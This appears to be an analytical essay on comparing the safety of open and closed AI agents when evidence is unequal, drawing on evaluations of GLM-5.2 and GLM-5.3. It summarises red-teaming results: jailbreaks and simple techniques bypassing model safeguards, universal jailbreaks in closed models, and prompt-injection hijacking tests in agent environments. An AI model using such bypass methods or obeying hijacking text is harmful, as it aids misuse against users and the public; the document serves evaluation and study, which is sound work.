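A simple count gives a sandbox the same weight as a warning message. Suppose the open agent has a sandbox and five other safeguards, and a sandbox is the only safeguard the closed agent's vendor admits leaving out. If the evaluator gives the sandbox a weight of 5 and every other safeguard a weight of 1, the open agent scores 10, while the closed agent still scores between 5 and 9. Any sandbox weight above 4 makes the open agent certain to lead, even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about either product.

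Weights for individual safeguards are hard to justify because safeguards overlap. A second check that blocks the same deletions as the first adds little, while a permission prompt and a sandbox may each catch what the other misses. A count of safeguards also ignores how well each one works, so a classifier that misses half of all attacks scores the same as one that misses 1%.

If one agent has every safeguard the other has, plus at least one more, and the shared ones work equally well, it scores higher whatever positive weight each safeguard is given. An evaluator can check for this only with an item-by-item list, so a published total should always come with that list.

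### Three policies for unequal evidence

An evaluator might use only evidence available for both agents. This policy is the easiest to defend to a vendor that complains of unfair treatment, because both products are judged on the same kinds of evidence. It also lets readers compare the results in one table. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, comes close to this policy by running the same tests on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and several closed models.

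Even identical tests required different arrangements for open and closed models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. For its capability tests, it used versions of the closed models that ordinary customers can't get, with the system-level safeguards switched off. The evidence an evaluator can gather on both kinds of model therefore depends partly on what access it has.

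The main objection to this policy is that it discards knowledge. Suppose the open agent's developers had described only three of its six safeguards. A comparison based only on documents would put the closed agent ahead by five to three, even though the evaluator has read the open agent's code and knows that the other three exist. The policy also lets a developer exclude everyone else's code from the comparison by refusing to publish its own.

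Evaluators can avoid this waste by using the best evidence for each agent and reporting their confidence separately. In the example, the evaluator would report that the open agent has six safeguards, based on the code of a pinned version, and that the closed agent has between two and nine, while its vendor claims five.

Turning the report into a single score can create false precision. The midpoint of the 5 to 9 range is 7, which would put the closed agent ahead of the open agent's 6 only because the evaluator knew less about the closed agent. Putting "80% confident" next to one agent and "60% confident" next to the other is also falsely precise unless someone has checked how often such judgments prove right. CAISI uses words instead, and calls GLM-5.2 "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. Readers can't tell what probability "probably" stands for, but they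 can judge the claim by looking at the number and type of attacks.

Alternatively, the evaluator could put the burden of proof on whoever withholds the evidence, because the vendor can often easily answer a question that outsiders can't answer at all. Courts in some countries reason similarly when they let a judge or jury assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt its case. This approach also encourages disclosure, though as the theory of voluntary disclosure shows, silence is weaker evidence against a developer that may have nothing to disclose.

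In the ten-safeguard example, this policy gives the same 6 to 5 result as counting unproven safeguards as absent, but a bank can decline to rely on the four unproven safeguards without claiming that they are missing. For that decision, it doesn't matter much whether the developer is hiding its test results or never ran the tests.

Some secrecy protects users, because an attacker who knows exactly which phrases a classifier flags can avoid them. But a vendor can disclose that a classifier exists, and how often it missed attacks in a named test, without publishing its rules. It can also show the rules to an evaluator who agrees to keep them confidential. Placing the burden of proof on a vendor is much easier to justify if it refuses all of these options than if it keeps only the rules secret.

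The burden should also fall on whichever side's information is missing, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Meta released what were then its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Anyone could download the models, but outsiders couldn't see how Meta had judged their risks.

Reporting the best evidence for each agent is the most sensible default, because it keeps all the findings without guessing at what is missing. Using only the kinds of evidence available for both agents suits head-to-head tests, where differences in method would distort the result. Putting the burden of proof on the vendor helps in deciding whether to rely on an agent, and works best when mistakes would be serious and the vendor can respond.

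### Which comparisons survive

Some comparative claims hold up when the evidence is unequal, and others need more than an outsider can usually obtain.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| "This safeguard is missing" | For an open harness, a reading of the code at a named version and setting; for a closed one, an admission by the vendor or a private inspection | Yes, but silence is not enough |
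| "A failed more often than B on this test, in these versions" | The same tasks and scoring, a record of the settings, and enough runs | Yes, for that test |
| "A is better documented" | Both developers' documents on the same date, graded against the same list | Yes, as a claim about documents |
| "A is safer overall" | A stated kind of harm, the important safeguards and how well they work, and rates of harm in ordinary use | Rarely |

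If a closed agent deletes a file without asking, it may have no approval prompt, the prompt may have failed, or an account setting may have switched it off. The evaluator should report the failure without assigning a cause.

"Safer overall" is also ambiguous about who is at risk. A company that gives an agent access to its files wants it to resist malicious e-mails and to ask before deleting things. The company may care little whether the agent would help a criminal build a cyberattack, but a government cares a great deal. So one agent can be the better choice for the company while the other is less dangerous to the public.

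If the bounds for two agents don't overlap on any of the harms that matter to a buyer, the buyer can still rank them despite the gaps in the evidence. More often, the buyer will be able to rank them on only one harm.

### Claims for and against openness

François and colleagues conclude that openness "can enhance safety" by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many people develop protections, and bringing more cultures into oversight. Their report covers the Columbia Convening, a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists held by Mozilla and Columbia University.

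The report describes specific benefits that openness makes possible. Developers who control their own safety tools don't have to worry about a provider changing the model unexpectedly. Access to a model's probability scores also lets testers calculate average precision, which measures how well a safety filter ranks harmful material above harmless material. They couldn't calculate it for commercial services that returned no such scores.

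The same report describes disadvantages. AI safety tools often don't work together, and François and colleagues say this particularly affects developers who use open models, because most closed models offered as a service have some built-in filters. They also found that defences against prompt injection in agents were limited. The evidence therefore supports the claim that openness gives outsiders more ways to improve safety, but it doesn't show that open agents are safer.

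Mozilla had made a much broader claim in a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison". Showing that openness reduces harm on balance would require comparing the harm from open and closed systems in similar use, which counts of published flaws don't do.

Supporters of open source make the opposite claim. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for public funding and infrastructure to make open models more widely usable. They write that openly released models "are often less safe than their closed counterparts", but cite no evidence for this in the same paragraph.

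One reason they give is that open models are often research projects that nobody prepared for everyday use. Another is that attacking a model to find its weaknesses, training it to behave well and monitoring it for new harms all take sustained investment, which volunteers and underfunded organisations can't reliably provide. The third is that developers make important safety decisions when they choose the training data, before outsiders receive the weights.

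These reasons make it plausible that open models often do worse on safety tests, but supporting that claim would require running the same tests on a representative set of open and closed models and reporting how many open ones did worse. In Chen and colleagues' agent tests, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B resisted more attacks than two closed GPT models, partly because it was less competent. One exception doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that these reasons aren't enough to establish how often open models do worse.

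Lack of money doesn't explain weak safeguards in every open model, either. According to CAISI, Z.ai had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, and its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. If GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than its closed rivals, Z.ai's priorities are a more likely cause than a shortage of volunteers.

Tan and colleagues also mention that researchers often can't verify which version of a closed model they are testing. The comparison therefore applies only to particular versions on a particular date and doesn't show that closed models are safer in general.

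### The tests of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 gives the strongest recent evidence that an open-weight model can have weaker safeguards than a closed one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

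The result supports a claim only about two models' refusals on those tasks, but The Next Web's headline extends it to open-weight AI and to safety in general. The article itself gives a reason for caution, reporting that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals on many topics) in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web adds that the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness in its own service, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

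SaferAI's unfinished benchmark doesn't measure how good Opus 4.7 is at hacking, because the model kept refusing. Scoring the refusals as failures would make the model look incapable, which is the same error as assuming a safeguard doesn't exist because it isn't documented.

CAISI's assessment gives a more mixed picture of GLM-5.2. It measured several kinds of safety separately:

| What CAISI tested | Result for GLM-5.2 |
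|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | It refused most, with and without a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks in which an agent builds a working exploit | It refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | It answered more of them than the US models did |
| Hijacking with publicly known attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with attacks adapted to each model | It resisted for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models |

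SaferAI found no refusals and CAISI found mostly refusals, but these findings don't necessarily conflict. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, while SaferAI's exploit tasks didn't. That difference apparently affected the model's responses, so whether GLM-5.2 refuses a hacking request depends on the wording. SaferAI's result also rests on only ten tasks. Even if those were a random sample of similar tasks, GLM-5.2 might refuse up to about 26% of them overall. All ten also came from a benchmark about a single program, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

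For the refusal and hijacking tests, CAISI ran the closed models with the safeguards the public gets, including any separate classifiers. It ran GLM-5.2 from the weights alone and cautions that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is fair for judging how much help a criminal could get, because a criminal can also download the weights. It can't show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less often than Anthropic trained its models to, because Anthropic's classifiers may account for some of the difference.

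CAISI also treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried to get around the refusals only with prompts and did not remove them from the weights. With the refusals removed, the model's capabilities set the limit on misuse.

In CAISI's tests of building exploits for Chrome's engine, GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible results, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. GLM-5.2 was therefore the least dangerous of the three in this respect without safeguards, but it may be the most dangerous when the public safeguards are on. A reader can't tell from "safer" or "less safe" alone which comparison the writer means.

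The capability gap between open and closed models is shrinking. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A smaller gap makes missing safeguards more serious, but these results don't measure the safeguards.

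Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, made a similar comparison with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and also an interest in defending its policy of restricting access to some of its own models because of their hacking skills.

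Anthropic has an interest in the result but may still be right. Outsiders can repeat the GLM-5.3 half of the test because the model's weights are public, but the Claude half depends on classifiers and accounts that Anthropic controls. Anthropic also describes GLM-5.3 as having no "meaningful safeguards". Calling the safeguards weak fits the evidence better, because a bypass rate of 64% means they held about a third of the time in at least one set of tests.

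### From a model to an agent

These GLM results all concern a model, but people can easily mistake them for results about agents. CAISI's hijacking test did run the models as agents, with tools for handling simulated e-mails, calendars and documents, but it did so in CAISI's own test environment. The results therefore don't show how often an attack would succeed against GLM-5.2 in OpenCode or Claude in Claude Code.

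The test set-up can change a model's scores. In CAISI's own evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. CAISI also notes that the scores it measures on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in the system prompt, the harness and the amount of text each model may produce. The set-up affects safety results as well as capability scores like these.

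François and colleagues write that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, companies that run the model locally must handle access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing themselves. One bank might put GLM-5.2 in a locked-down container and review every action, while another gives it an unrestricted command line. The risk to their files would be very different, even though both use the same open-weight model.

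GLM-5.2's refusals also can't be used to judge an open harness that calls a closed model, such as Codex CLI running a GPT model behind OpenAI's filters. Anyone claiming that "open agents are less safe" would have to specify whether they mean agents with open harnesses, open-weight models or both.

Supporters of openness make the same mistake if they credit an open harness with benefits that depend on public weights. To apply either side's argument to a particular agent, an evaluator has to find out which of its parts are open and then test the combination that people will run.
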